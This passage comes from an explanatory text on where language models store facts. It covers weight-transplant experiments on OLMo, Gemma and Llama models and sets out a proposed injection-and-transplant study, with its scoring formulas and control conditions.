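In another experiment, Feng and colleagues moved a learned way of using facts from one model to another. They assigned each city an animal and invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They first trained OLMo-7B on "dax" sentences for 80 names, then on the matching "wug" sentences. The weight change from the second stage should contain whatever the model had learned about getting from a city to its animal. They added that change to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same 80 names:

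$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\,\text{Impl}F} - W_F)$$

Here $F$ is the original set of facts, $F'$ is the set with different cities, and $\text{Impl}F$ is the set of sentences that follow from $F$.

For the new cities, the average rank of the right animal improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that instead added the weight change from a model that had learned the "wug" sentences without the "dax" facts, the rank was 8.38. The weight change from the second stage therefore let the model use facts that were absent from that stage's training data. This is better evidence for a reusable retrieval mechanism than seeing such a mechanism appear at some checkpoint would be.

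But the transplant moved some of what the model had memorised in the second stage, as well as the ability to retrieve facts. The rank of the original animals also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, although these were now wrong answers. Training changes weights for several reasons at once, so a transplant can carry both stored facts and the means of using them.

### Using new weights at only some words

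In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma, Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B on invented facts about film casts, such as which actors appeared together. To test where in a prompt the new weights matter, they then ran each prompt with the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the others.

Replacing a component's weights avoids a weakness of causal tracing. Causal tracing replaces a hidden state, which includes everything that earlier layers have added to it, so the effect may come from any of those layers. When researchers replace the weights instead, the component still receives the state that the earlier layers computed.

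In all four models, using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored almost all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere except those two positions restored almost none. In some models, one of the two positions was enough for many answers. With new weights only at the last token, the right actor was among Gemma's top five tokens for 53% of prompts, compared with 100% after full fine-tuning. With new weights only at the name, the figure for GPT-2 XL was 28%.

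The 53% is hard to reconcile with the standard account, in which feed-forward layers add the relevant information at the subject. The original weights had processed the name and contained nothing about the invented casts, so the new information must have entered at the end of the prompt. This late route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama 3.

To find the components involved, Nief and colleagues needed a second model that had learned the task but not the answers. Models trained on "A starred with B" usually can't name A when given B, so they trained one model on the casts in both directions and the other in one direction only. The second model had learned the type of sentence but not the link in the direction tested.

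At the last token, the researchers moved the feed-forward weights and attention's output matrix from the first model to the second. The output matrix transforms what the attention heads have gathered before adding it to the hidden state. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving these weights in the last quarter of the layers restored most of the performance. The weights that determine which tokens attention draws on made little difference, provided that both models had been trained on the same type of sentence. Moving the feed-forward layers without the output matrix worked noticeably less well, so some of the information that distinguished one actor from another seems to have been in the attention layers.

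Top-five accuracy is a lenient measure, and the researchers chose it partly because the hybrids often ranked a common word such as "the" first. The training sentences also followed a few templates. When the team fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films, along with reworded versions, the name or the last token alone was less effective, but the two together still restored nearly all of the performance.

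### A transplant experiment for pretraining

All these experiments on facts used fine-tuning, which may store facts differently from pretraining. In pretraining a fact is a tiny part of each batch, and the model has to keep it while learning from everything else. Researchers could test storage under those conditions by combining injection with transplants:

1. Resume OLMo-7B from a checkpoint at about 500 billion tokens, with its saved training state, and train it on its original batches. This is the *plain run*.
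2. Resume it again with the same batches, but inject varied texts about 100 invented facts, such as "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk". This is the *fact run*.
3. Repeat the fact run with the answers exchanged between countries, so that Velmora's capital is now Ostrin and Tarsk belongs to another country. This is the *exchange run*.
4. Move the weight differences between these models one component at a time, and test the resulting hybrids without further training.

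Suppose $\ell(\theta)$ is the average log probability of the right answers for a model with weights $\theta$, and $\Delta_C$ is the difference between the fact run and the plain run in component $C$ alone. Two scores then describe the component:

$$\text{insertion} = \frac{\ell(\theta_{\text{plain}} + \Delta_C) - \ell(\theta_{\text{plain}})}{\ell(\theta_{\text{fact}}) - \ell(\theta_{\text{plain}})}$$

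$$\text{removal} = \frac{\ell(\theta_{\text{fact}}) - \ell(\theta_{\text{fact}} - \Delta_C)}{\ell(\theta_{\text{fact}}) - \ell(\theta_{\text{plain}})}$$

If the log probability is −9 in the plain run and −4 in the fact run, the gain is 5. If inserting one feed-forward layer's change into the plain model raises the log probability to −6, that layer's insertion score is 60% (3 of 5). If undoing the same change in the fact model lowers the log probability to −7.5, the layer's removal score is 70% (3.5 of 5).

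High scores could still come from a component that only helps the model handle sentences about invented capitals. The exchange run is meant to rule this out. Both injected runs contain the same countries, cities and wordings, so they give the model the same practice at retrieval. They differ only in how they pair cities with countries, which is the information a store must hold. If moving one layer from the exchange run into the fact run changes the answer for Velmora from Tarsk to Ostrin, that layer's weights hold the information that differs between the runs.

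| Explanation | Insert into the plain model | Remove from the fact model | Replace with the version from the exchange run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component stores the facts | Most of the gain returns | Most of the gain disappears | Answers change to the exchanged ones |
| The component only retrieves | Little or no gain | A loss, possibly for other facts too | Answers stay the same |
| Several components hold copies | Most of the gain returns from each one | Little loss from any one | Answers mostly stay the same |
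| Many components each hold a part | A small gain from each one | A small loss from each one | Each replacement moves the probabilities slightly |

Copies and retrieval both leave the answers in the last column largely unchanged, so researchers need the insertion score to tell them apart. A distributed trace requires a further test, in which researchers move larger and larger groups of components. If each of the 32 feed-forward layers restores 3% of the gain and all of them together restore 95%, the layers' contributions add up. If each layer restores almost nothing but all together restore 95%, the layers depend on one another, and assigning each a share of the fact would be misleading.

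Insertion can also fail for a component that stores the fact. If the model learned a new way to retrieve the facts during the fact run, the plain model may be unable to use them. Researchers would then have to insert the component together with a partner that helps retrieve the fact. To check that the partner supplies only retrieval, they could take its weight change from a run that learned entirely different capitals, much as Feng and colleagues moved a way of using facts to a model with other facts. If the partner works just as well with that weight change, it can't be supplying the information about Velmora.

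### What to test after each transplant

Testing recall of the injected sentences is not enough, because a component might store a phrase without the fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models that memorised biographies almost perfectly. After training on questions about some of the people, they still answered almost no questions about the others. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a similar result mathematically for a one-layer model, which can fail to retrieve stored facts if later training covers too few of the ways the original texts expressed the relation. The experiment should therefore test each hybrid on paraphrases that were not in the injected texts and on questions that require using the fact. Only questions of the second kind separated early from late layers in OLMo-7B.

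Control facts would show whether a transplant affects more than the injected facts. Some should be invented capitals that appeared in neither run, to detect a general improvement on such sentences, and others should be real capitals that the model already knew, to detect damage. The controls should closely resemble the injected facts, because similar material interferes most. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on an invented concept together with 100 others, the average probability of the right answers was 0.58 when the others were very similar and 0.76 when they were very different.

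The researchers would also need to know how large a score can arise by chance. Any small change makes two training runs drift apart, so the weight differences between the fact run and the plain run include some unrelated to the facts. For comparison, they could train a second plain run with a few unrelated documents replaced and measure how its weights differ from those of the first. If moving these differences changes the probability of "Tarsk" as much as moving those from the fact run, the apparent effect is noise. It would be unwise to test only the components whose weights changed most, even to save effort. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026), which moves groups of layers between models to improve reasoning, found that its measure of internal change didn't follow the size of the weight changes.

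A positive control would test whether the transplants can locate a fact when its layer is already known. Barez and colleagues describe *gradient routing*, a technique that lets chosen training examples update only chosen weights. Researchers could use it to write the invented facts into one feed-forward layer, then run the transplants without telling the analysts which layer it was. If the transplants don't identify that layer, they can't be trusted to locate facts stored by ordinary training.

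Testing would take much less compute than training. OLMo-7B has 1,058 components, counting every attention head, every feed-forward layer and the input and output embeddings. With 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens each, inserting and removing every component means processing about 42 million tokens, compared with about 6 billion for a single resumed run of 1,500 steps. It would therefore be practical to repeat the transplants at several points after the last exposure. If one layer restores most of the gain after 50 steps but little of what remains after 1,500, the surviving memory depends on other weights. Smaller units could also be tested. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) searches for the smallest set of individual parameters that restores recall, which would show whether a whole layer is needed or only a few of its neurons.

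Parts of the resumed models should also work together better than the two halves of Nguyen and colleagues' hybrid. The resumed models start from the same checkpoint and train briefly on nearly the same data, so their internal representations have little time to diverge. Transplants between checkpoints at 50 and 500 billion tokens would be much harder to interpret.

Feng and colleagues' work comes closest to this design. They used an OLMo pretraining checkpoint, estimated the effect of each component's weight change, and tested implications as well as the facts themselves. But they fine-tuned the model on the facts alone and approximated the replacements. The OLMo injection study used more realistic training conditions, mixing facts into resumed pretraining, but it measured only the model's answers.

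Even a clear result would apply first to facts that appeared about ten times in the training data. The fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital may have appeared in thousands of documents over hundreds of billions of tokens, and the model could have stored it in several places. No plain run without that fact exists. To create one, researchers would have to remove every text that links Canada with Ottawa and repeat most of pretraining, and by then the two models might have diverged too far for their parts to be swapped.
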